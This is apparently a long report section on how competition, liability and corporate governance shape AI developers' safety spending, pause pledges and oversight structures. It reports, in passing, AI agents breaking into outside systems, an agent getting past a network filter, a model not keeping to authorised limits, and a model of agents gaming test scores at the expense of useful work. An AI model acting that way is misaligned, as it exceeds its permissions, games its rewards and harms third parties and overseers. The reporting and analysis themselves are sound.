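Fixing many ordinary faults brings in customers, although all these models treat safety as a cost that does not. A bank will not keep a chatbot that insults its clients or invents interest rates, so a developer that fixes these faults can sell more. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that fierce competition should lead developers to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, and notes that such investment is hard to tell apart from improving the product. It also argues that developers neglect research into catastrophic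 risks.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies how the reward for safety passes along a supply chain. One developer sells access to its model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the model gives bad advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses money and reputation. Both the developer and the agencies can pay for further safety training.

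Competition makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others, which is a gain for that agency but not for the industry as a whole. Much the same mechanism pushes up spending on speed in a race.

The developer may spend too little because it has to bargain for its share of the benefit. Suppose that $6 million of training would save ten agencies $1 million each. If the developer could raise its fees by only half of those savings, it would collect $5 million, so it would not do the training. The agencies could each train their own version of the model, but together they would pay for similar work ten times. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard raises investment, though a strict one lowers profits and might drive the developer out of the market.

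Tsoy excludes catastrophes and studies only smaller errors that more training data can reduce. The businesses in his model also bear the losses from their own accidents, so his result does not cover harm to outsiders.

Prices may also restrain AI systems themselves. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, considered firms that give computing power to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. An agent's objective is partly the firm's profit and partly a score that the firm does not value, such as one earned by passing a test without solving the problem. The agent may therefore divert computing power from useful work to raising its score.

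When agents throughout the economy divert AI work from useful tasks, useful AI work becomes scarce. Firms then want fewer workers to use alongside it, so wages fall and each remaining unit of useful AI work earns more profit. Because the agents' objective includes profit, they divert less than they otherwise would.

A shared risk weakens this restraint. Suppose diversion creates a 10% chance of an accident that destroys half of all output. The expected profit from useful work falls by 5%, but an agent's test score is worth as much as before. The agent therefore diverts more, which raises the risk again. As a result, an economy can settle into either low or high diversion.

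Owners can pay to check what their agents are doing, but if they all do so, wages rise and cancel part of the benefit. Pinter finds that moving some money from extra AI capacity to checking can leave people better off, though a firm acting alone ignores the risk its capacity creates for others.

To estimate how large these effects might plausibly be, Pinter asked frontier AI models to suggest values for the quantities in his equations. Their central estimates imply little diversion and little extra danger from the shared risk. He treats the exercise as exploratory, and it is weak evidence because nobody has measured how much weight real systems give to such scores.

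### What a company can lose

Even a developer that had to pay for every accident might invest too little in preventing the worst ones, because limited liability means its shareholders can lose only the value of their shares.

If a developer is worth $1 trillion and its system has a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $200 billion. But the shareholders can lose at most $1 trillion, so their own expected loss is at most $10 billion. A $15 billion safeguard that removed the whole risk would therefore leave them worse off.

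Limited liability also affects which safeguards a developer thinks are worth buying. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening, an emergency plan that cut the harm from $20 trillion to $5 trillion would save the public $150 billion in expectation, but it would save the shareholders nothing because the company would be bankrupt either way. A profit-seeking developer therefore has some reason to make a catastrophe less likely, but no reason to make it smaller unless it can reduce the damage to less than the company is worth.

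A developer worth $20 billion with the same system would have at most $200 million at stake. Companies that make cheap imitations of frontier models may therefore have weaker financial reasons for care than the leaders do. Competition can also reduce the leaders' stake. If a price war benefited customers but cut the larger developer's value to $250 billion, its greatest expected loss would fall from $10 billion to $2.5 billion.

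Founders, employees and investors would all be harmed by an AI catastrophe, which gives them reasons for caution that are not reflected in a developer's share price. A pension fund invested across the whole stock market would lose far more on its other holdings than on one AI developer, so it might want more caution than the developer's own value justifies. The fund would need votes to insist on this, and some developers' outside investors do not have them.

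### The record of airlines

Air travel offers a rough test of whether competition and thin profits make companies less safe. The United States stopped controlling airline fares and routes after 1978. New airlines entered, fares fell, and several established airlines eventually went bankrupt. If competition had led airlines to skimp on maintenance, we would expect crashes to have increased.

Rose's *Fear of Flying* examined whether airline safety had declined since deregulation. Accident rates kept falling, as they had for decades, and data for 1955 to 1990 show no statistically significant effect of deregulation. New airlines looked riskier per passenger in one seven-year period, but only three of the nineteen had any passenger deaths on domestic flights, each in a single accident. Data on so few accidents can't rule out a modest increase in danger, and better aircraft might have hidden one.

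Weak finances seem to reduce safety. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that lower profits were associated with more accidents and incidents, particularly at smaller airlines. An airline short of money may put off maintenance or hire less experienced crews, and it has less future profit to lose from an accident. But bad management could cause both the low profits and the accidents, so the correlation doesn't prove that giving an airline more money would make it safer.

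In a later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, Madsen found that airlines were safest when their profitability was much higher or much lower than in the recent past (BYU News, *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*). For every 10% by which profitability missed or exceeded its target, an accident was 7% less likely. An airline just short of its target may be tempted to cut safety spending slightly, whereas one far short cannot make up the difference that way.

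This resembles the race models' finding that close rivals are the most dangerous. If the pattern holds for AI, a developer a few weeks behind the leader would need more watching than one a year behind or comfortably ahead. But Madsen compared a company's profits with its own past profits, and nobody has tested the idea on AI developers.

Airlines also had strong reasons to avoid crashes. A crash kills the airline's own customers and crew, it makes the news the same day, and investigators usually find the cause. Under deregulation, the government stopped setting fares but continued to inspect airlines, and the Federal Aviation Administration kept its power to certify aircraft and ground an airline. Passengers got lower fares without a detectable loss of safety. By contrast, an AI developer's worst accident might mainly harm outsiders, long after the decision that caused it.

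## What private AI developers have done about safety under commercial pressure

No frontier developer seems to publish an audited figure for its safety spending. Anthropic's IPO was the best chance so far to get one, since a prospectus contains audited accounts and US law lets investors sue over misleading statements in it. But the draft prospectus that Reuters reviewed in September gave no figure for safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic released the public version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. The Indian Express (2026) detailed the revenue, computing costs and losses in that version but mentioned no separate safety budget.

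If companies published an audited figure for safety spending each year, outsiders could see whether it grows with the business and whether it falls when a rival pulls ahead. Without one, nobody can directly check whether competition reduces safety budgets as the race models predict. Companies would also need a common definition of safety spending. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests clearly counts, but training it to follow instructions accurately is harder to classify because it also makes the model easier to sell.

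In the draft, Anthropic told investors that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers, and that its returns are unclear. Business Today's *‘Resist shutdown, conceal info’* reports that Anthropic also wrote that it believed the market would reward reliable and secure systems. Both statements can be true because customers pay for some kinds of safety but not others.

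### Computing power, staff and outside ratings

The best available number comes from Anthropic, which used about 6% of its AI research computing for safety work in a sample week in July 2026, and 12% of the part that AI itself carried out, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Reuters). Anthropic called these figures conservative because it counted work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) adds the company's caveat that some safety research depends more on people than on computing. The figures also rely on Anthropic's own classification of the work and cover only one week, which is too short to show a trend.

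Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including the cost of serving customers. If 6% of that had gone to safety, it would have come to about $540 million. The true amount, by Anthropic's own method of counting, must be lower, because the 6% applies only to research.

Developers also lose revenue when they turn customers away for safety reasons. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms, and it keeps earning from them while it investigates. On revenue of about $33 billion, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Many of these customers may have done nothing dangerous, but stricter enforcement could still cost Anthropic more than it spends on computing for safety.

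Safety staff numbers are even harder to find. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the company's group working on the long-term risks of very capable AI had shrunk from about 30 people to about 16. This count comes from one former employee and is two years old.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that date, over four years. Because the pledge covered a fixed amount, it would shrink as a share of OpenAI's total computing power as that total grew. If the total tripled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than 1% of it by 2026.

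OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, when the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised it, and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. OpenAI had not published how it allocated computing power, so outsiders learned of the shortfall only when people left and talked.

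Some outside researchers have tried to measure developers' safety effort by counting publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used an AI model to sort several hundred publications by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by title, and found that the safety share of Anthropic's publications had fallen steadily. The author concedes that Anthropic may have begun to publish more about its products. Counting titles also gives a short post the same weight as a year's work, so the result is weak evidence about spending on safety.

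The most thorough outside rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and survey answers from five of the companies.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D |
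| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers plans and research for preventing AI from causing human extinction or a similar catastrophe. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

The grades need to be read with care. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk and organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training. It gives companies credit for answering its survey, and each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators. The index mostly measures policies, tests and disclosure, so a company that does careful work in private will score badly. The evidence ends on 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect that summer's incidents and pauses.

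Still, the gap between Anthropic and Mistral is too wide for the choice of weights to explain. These companies compete for many of the same customers, yet some take far more visible care over safety than others. Competition evidently leaves managers considerable choice about safety, at least for now.

### How much spending the risk would justify

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks how much of its income a society should give up to lower the chance that AI kills everyone. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. He counts only people alive today, so his argument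 does not depend on how future generations are valued.

In his model the best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V.

Here δ is the risk of extinction, V is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests cautious values of 1% for δ, 180 for V and 0.01 for η, which give 1.8%.

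Jones's fuller calculation assumes a 1% risk that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years. If the risk is 0.5%, the figure drops to 8.3%. Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly drawn assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was tiny or the spending did too little to reduce it.

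These results look too high by the paper's own figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP, yet Jones values removing all the removable risk at only 0.6 years of GDP. The equations appear to include ten years of spending in the calculation of how far the risk falls, but only one year in the calculation of the cost.

If the model counts the cost of all ten years of spending, the best amount to spend under Jones's main assumptions is zero. Spending a full year's GDP would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, a benefit worth about 30% of a year's GDP. With this correction, the best amount is 8.3% of GDP if the risk is 5%, and 15.8% if it is 10%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. People who accept those estimates can therefore still use the model to defend an enormous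 budget, though anyone who puts the risk at 1% would need a different argument for one.

The first few billion dollars of safety spending may do far more good than Jones's model implies. On his assumptions, $1 billion removes only about 0.002% of the removable risk. If it instead paid for research that removed 1% of the removable risk, and the total risk were 1%, it would save an expected 17,000 American lives, worth $170 billion. Nobody knows how effective the next billion would be, and this matters more to a developer setting next year's budget than the best share of GDP to spend on safety.

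One percent of US GDP is roughly $300 billion a year, about 280 times what Anthropic would spend if it used 6% of all its computing for safety. The comparison is a little unfair to the company because Jones's total covers everything a society gives up, which could include income lost through slower development. Jones doesn't expect developers to pay for all of it voluntarily, and he asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research.

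### Promises that depend on rivals

Two companies have safety policies that take their competitors' behavior into account. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI announced that it "may adjust" these requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and it would announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

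Anthropic's change went further. When it introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, the company said the policy would require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company with a large lead loses the least by pausing, so the commitment no longer applies when pausing would do more harm to Anthropic's business.

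The Future of Life Institute reports that Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

This is fairly strong evidence that competition weakens commitments, because the companies give competition as the reason. In its defence, Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a pause by one company would be easier to arrange than a joint one but would mainly change which company leads (reported in The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude*). The race models partly support this argument, since in most of them rivals slow down only a little when one developer does. But they also suggest that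 a believable promise has some value, and a company that has withdrawn one will find it harder to make another that is believed.

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their bans on military applications between 2024 and 2026. Defence contracts are an obvious commercial motive, though some executives may believe that democracies need the technology. Anthropic, however, gave up a Pentagon contract rather than drop its remaining limits.

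A company that weakens a written promise may still act carefully. A few months after dropping its pledge, Anthropic delayed a training run. But without the pledge, outsiders could no longer predict when the company would stop, or hold it to that.

### Pauses, delays and a shelved model

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents about a week later. It then paused part of the reinforcement learning for its latest models, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. Axios reported in August that the pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, as it disclosed in *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

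In a similar case, four of Anthropic's models got into other organisations' computer systems during security tests because an outside testing company had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic then suspended certain cybersecurity tests and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped again in September, when it announced that it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools, which let a model act on other software. Accounts of the cause differ. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, said the trigger was an agent that got past a network filter during training on 20 September. The Associated Press connected the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume when confident in its additional safeguards.

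On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), Anthropic's prospectus revealed that the company had delayed the first stage of training for a new frontier model by more than a month. It did so to better protect the model and its other intellectual property against theft. A thief could run a stolen model without any safeguards, so the public gained from this delay. But the delay also protected Anthropic's most valuable asset, so a company with no interest in public safety might have done the same.

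None of these decisions came with a published cost, but Anthropic warned investors that such delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% on the quarter before. If revenue kept growing at that rate, and a month's delay to one model pushed all later sales back by a month, Anthropic would lose about 12% of its revenue in the following quarter, or nearly $3 billion.

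The real loss was probably much smaller, because the company kept selling and improving its other models. But even a fraction of $3 billion could exceed what it spent on computing for safety over the same months. Delay may therefore be the most expensive safety measure developers take, and the figures on the share of computing used for safety don't include it.

Anthropic could afford to delay the run, since Mowshowitz calculates that it had about $131 billion on hand. He blames the slower growth of that quarter mainly on customers' dislike of some of Anthropic's models and on a strong rival product from OpenAI. The race models would predict that a company in that situation would hurry, but Anthropic still delayed the run.

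Each company acted alone in all these cases, whatever its policy said about rivals. It is less clear whether they acted in time. OpenAI's first pause and Anthropic's suspensions came after their models had broken into other people's systems. OpenAI's second pause followed further incidents, so the safeguards it had added in August were not enough. But OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before release because of its own test results, and Anthropic restricted Mythos in April before anyone had misused it. Anthropic also delayed its training run before any known theft, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, which he announced on 30 November.

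The record has a bias that is hard to correct, because companies announce the pauses they make but not their decisions against pausing. The incidents also embarrassed both companies in front of regulators and, in Anthropic's case, future shareholders, so some of this caution may fade once those groups are watching less closely. All the stoppages of known length lasted weeks. They show that a private developer will accept a short delay to fix a specific fault, but it remains unknown whether one would stop for a year because nobody understood its models well enough.

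### Calls for a joint slowdown

The companies want other developers to join them in any longer pause. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute found the same conditions in every such call. Several well-funded developers in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time, on identical terms that others could verify. No company offered to pause first, and the proposals didn't specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

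Pressure grew over the summer, partly from inside the companies. By 28 July, 1,134 people had signed a public statement by employees of frontier developers, 867 of them by name, according to a saved copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). In September, Amodei published an essay calling for government regulation and a wider slowdown. Altman agreed that development needed pacing but argued that companies could do this themselves, Ghaffary reported for Bloomberg in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. President Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax".

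Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. The race models show that a company can hold this position sincerely. But a company that wanted to look responsible without slowing down could take it too, because an industry-wide slowdown would require Chinese agreement, which may never come.

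The companies could make their offer to slow down more believable by building the means to verify a slowdown before anyone agrees to one, and they have begun to do so. Anthropic published its computing shares in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and said it expected them to shift if developers coordinated on pace.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that every developer log all its computing work and let auditors check the log. In their example, a slowdown cuts the share of computing used to make models more capable from 66% to 20%, while the company keeps serving customers. They think that a basic version of this system would be too easy to cheat but that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to confirm such a cut, but probably not to check a safety share as small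 as the one Anthropic reported.

OpenAI released internal figures for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen before, and proposed that developers use it when they set shared safety standards. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood, and Altman hoped that the field could agree on common limits. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out a serious weakness in the measure, which is that it covers only the first stage of training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and nearly all the progress between them came from later stages. A limit on perplexity alone would have done little to slow the company in those years.

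## Whether a company's charter can protect safety from its investors

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a type of company that Delaware created in 2013. An ordinary board must act in the best interests of the company, but the directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public purpose named in its charter. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

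CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* explains that enforcement is weak. The company must report on its progress at least every two years, but the law requires no independent audit. Shareholders who hold at least 2% of the stock, or $2 million worth of it, can sue directors who neglect the company's public benefit purpose. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, about 24,000 shares would meet the $2 million threshold, so finding a plaintiff would be easy.

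A suit against the directors would be much harder to win than to bring. Anthropic told investors that the law protects its directors if they make an informed, disinterested decision that considers all three interests. A board could meet that test whether it delayed a model for a year or released it at once. A hospital harmed by the model could not sue the board for neglecting the company's public purpose unless it owned enough shares.

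The legal form therefore allows caution but does not require it. In 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that a public benefit corporation up for sale need not get the highest reasonable price, so a cautious board could turn down a bidder it thought reckless.

### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Because the law leaves directors so much discretion, it matters who chooses them. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The single share that gives the trust this power carries no claim on profits and generally no other vote. The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company and expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security.

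The founders' special share has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use it, so any four can decide (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If no majority forms, the share generally follows the votes of ordinary shareholders. Libnanews' *Anthropic* also reports that if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day period begins, after which the company takes the share back without payment.

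Employees other than the founders get a class of stock that votes only on certain matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Before the listing, outside investors had more say over the trust's future. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the trust's lawyers described a supermajority of stockholders as a check on the trustees. The required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, lists two ways to change the trust under the earlier charter, one depending on 75% of the founders' voting stock and the other on 85% of all voting power.

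If the 85% route survived the listing and counts the founders' special share, outside investors cannot use it alone, because all shareholders other than the founders have only 49.9% of the votes between them. The listing would then have made the trust safer from outside investors, but not from founders backed by their staff.

### A disputed release

Suppose tests of a new model raise doubts, and the trust's four directors want to delay its release by three months. The founders want to release it now because a rival has just launched a better product. The board can order the delay by four votes to three. The founders' 50.1% does not help them at this point, because shareholders do not vote on releases.

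However, four votes is the minimum for a majority, so the founders need to persuade only one of the four directors. The trust would also lose its majority if one of its seats were empty, because its directors would then be three out of six. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report in September that one of the seven seats was vacant. The trust can replace a director who changes sides, but finding and briefing a successor might take longer than the founders need to release the model.

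If the founders defied the board, the directors could dismiss the chief executive. The trust could not, because its power is over who sits on the board, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. Dismissal would be risky because other founders might leave too, including the people best able to investigate the model the board was worried about. Besides the chief executive and president, the founders include the heads of computing, science and model architecture, and the leader of research into how the models work internally.

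OpenAI's directors tried something similar in November 2023, when they dismissed Altman. He returned within five days, after pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees who held valuable equity. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that Anthropic's general counsel assured worried investors and clients that this could not happen at his company. TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reports that Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought it could.

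Employees could be just as important in a dispute at Anthropic, since the founders would need their votes to overrule the trust. Many own shares that could lose value during a long delay, though some joined because they worry about safety. Each founder kept about 240 million shares after the offering, so a 10% fall from the offer price would cost each about $2 billion. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, which would reduce each founder's personal loss to about $400 million. As in Glaeser and Shleifer's model of non-profits, money that founders cannot spend on themselves should tempt them less, though they may care a great deal about what their charities could do with it.

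The trustees have no financial stake, but the directors may have one. Financial Express reported that Christopher Liddell, one of the two members of the board's safety and risk committee, planned to buy about $3 million of shares in the offering. It also reported that a charitable fund set up by Reed Hastings, the lead independent director, had expressed interest in buying up to $300 million.

The trust's directors could probably win a delay of a few weeks, because the founders would need time to organise a vote against them and would have to defend that vote in public. A year-long delay looks much harder to sustain if the founders and staff are united against it.

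Investors would have little direct say in such a dispute, but they could put pressure on the company through its need for money. Anthropic's cash would cover the $69.8 billion of purchases and leases due within a year, but not the roughly $895 billion it has committed to in total. Later payments will depend on money from customers, new shareholders or lenders. Amodei has said he hopes to borrow at some point, and lenders can attach conditions to a loan even though they have no votes.

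Protecting a company from its investors does not always favour safety. Some Meta shareholders wanted more caution over children's safety than management did, but they could not require it because the company's founder has voting control. Meta resisted shareholder activists on the issue for years, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it.

### OpenAI's foundation and its postponed listing

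OpenAI began as a non-profit. When it restructured in October 2025, its business became a public benefit corporation, and the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares. The foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. The foundation's safety and security committee can order the company to halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Anthropic's trust has no direct power to halt a release.

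The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, secured these terms in return for allowing the restructuring. The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, though he can attend the company's board meetings. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' interests.

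This mission-only rule is stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance. In the disputed release, Anthropic's directors would be right to count the lost revenue, but OpenAI's directors would break their charter by doing so. They could still argue that a quick release served the mission, perhaps because it kept a less careful rival from taking the lead. The foundation's independence was also limited at the start, since nearly all its directors sat on the company's board.

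Public officials can hold OpenAI to its agreement without owning shares, but they can also agree to loosen it. In a paper reported on by Fortune (2026), the scholar Fried compares the two companies and calls Anthropic's structure the better model, but says that Anthropic has not solved the underlying tension. The article also quotes a warning that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if its structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation.

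OpenAI has since put off its listing, perhaps until 2027. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering*, Altman told staff that the world might change in surprising ways as AI began to improve itself, and that "there might be good reasons to be a private company during that time". An earlier Decoder article, citing the New York Times, attributed the delay to Altman holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion.

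Both reasons may have played a part. If Altman meant that public shareholders would make it harder to slow down, he did not expect the mission-only rule to protect the company completely. He may instead have been thinking of financial disclosure or a volatile share price. Staying private would not free OpenAI from investors, because it still has to raise money from them.

### Rivals that the charter does not bind

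Even a charter that worked perfectly would bind only one company. *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*, a paper in the journal *Management Science*, concludes that a safety-minded developer could not prevent the harm from rivals' unrestricted products. It reaches this conclusion even though its assumptions favor the safety-minded developer: the risks are real, safe products are possible, and some funders will pay for them even at the expense of profit.

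The difficulty is that taking customers from a rival is expensive once both products exist. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rival's model has no safeguards and is worth $30 a month to a typical user, while a safer model is worth $22 because it refuses some requests. Either one costs $5 a month per user to run. The rival would cut its price almost to $5 before it gave up a customer, so the safer developer would have to pay the user $3 a month to switch, and would lose $8 including running costs. With 100 million users, that comes to $9.6 billion a year. The rival can predict that nobody will fund such losses for long, so it builds its product anyway.

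The result is weaker if building the rival product costs a lot. If the safer developer merely sold at cost, the rival could charge up to $13 and keep every user, earning $9.6 billion a year. The rival would stay out only if development cost more than that. A leading developer might have to spend that much, but an imitator like DeepSeek could probably spend much less.

The outcome also depends on which customers prefer which product. If a bank values the safer model more, the safer developer can win its business at a profit. A criminal who wants help with an attack will not switch to the safer model, even at a discount. But if most ordinary customers behaved like the bank, the rival might not earn enough from its remaining customers to pay for training.

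Anthropic is less able to sell at a loss than the developer in the paper, because its investors expect a return. But the paper is about harm from rivals' products, and a charter might still reduce harm from a company's own products.

A safety-minded company can also influence its rivals without undercutting them on price. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on Anthropic's promises, other developers adopted versions of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, although Anthropic was worth only about $4 billion when it published the policy. But competitors may also have followed Anthropic in weakening their pledges to pause.

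A leading developer can also make regulation easier to pass by showing that a safeguard is affordable, or by supporting a law that its competitors call impossible. Regulation would address the problem in the *Management Science* paper directly, since a government can forbid an unrestricted product without competing with it. Anthropic's support has not been enough so far, as Trump showed when he dismissed Amodei's call for regulation.

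Competition for staff may give rivals a more immediate reason to take care. Jan Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI, where he said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, according to a Fortune headline. A developer that keeps losing good researchers over safety has a commercial reason to change. But when Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, they created another competitor at the frontier, and in most of the race models an extra competitor makes everyone hurry more.

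### What would show that the structure works

Investors bought shares that gave them no control, paying more than Anthropic's planned range of $70 to $78, and the shares closed the first day at about $97 (The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026)). This demand is poor evidence that buyers approved of the trust. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) cites an estimate that index-tracking funds would buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year, and those funds buy regardless of what they think of a company's governance. One analyst suggested that other buyers were afraid of missing out.

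Some commentators had doubts before the listing. PitchBook's analysts (2026) gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8.0 before seeing the prospectus, but thought the details could move it anywhere from 5.5 to 8.5. Michael Hiltzik, in the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, objected that shareholders could do nothing about bad management. He also found it unclear what would happen if the trustees lost faith in the founders' commitment to safety. Courts have decided very few cases about public benefit corporations, so legal scholars have little precedent to draw on.

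Amodei announced Anthropic's latest training delay eleven days after the listing, which suggests going public did not immediately stop the founders from slowing down. The announcement is almost no evidence about the trust, because the founders wanted the delay.

The best evidence that the charter protects safety would be a case where the trust's directors held back a model against the founders' wishes, and continued to do so while a rival took customers. Anthropic could disclose such a dispute some months later, when the details were no longer commercially sensitive. It could also let an outside auditor check its report every two years on its public purpose. Trust seats that stayed empty for months would be a bad sign, as would a vote by founders and employees to overrule the trustees.

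Years without open conflict would be hard to interpret, because the founders might be so careful that the trustees never need to object, or the trustees might be giving way in private. It would help to know whether the trustees see safety test results before a release and have their own advisers to explain them. If they depend on the founders for both, they may not learn about problems they would object to.

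## Prices and service quality under private control

Developers sell access to their models by subscription, by negotiated contract and by the token, a short piece of text that is often a word or part of one. *PCF All The Way Down* (2026), a paper that itemises the AI work behind it, lists OpenAI's prices for a model called GPT-6 Sol. A million tokens cost $2 when the customer sends them, $0.20 when they are already stored from an earlier request, and $10 when the model writes them. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee for use up to a limit. Large customers negotiate discounts, usually in private. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who paid by usage, according to The Indian Express.

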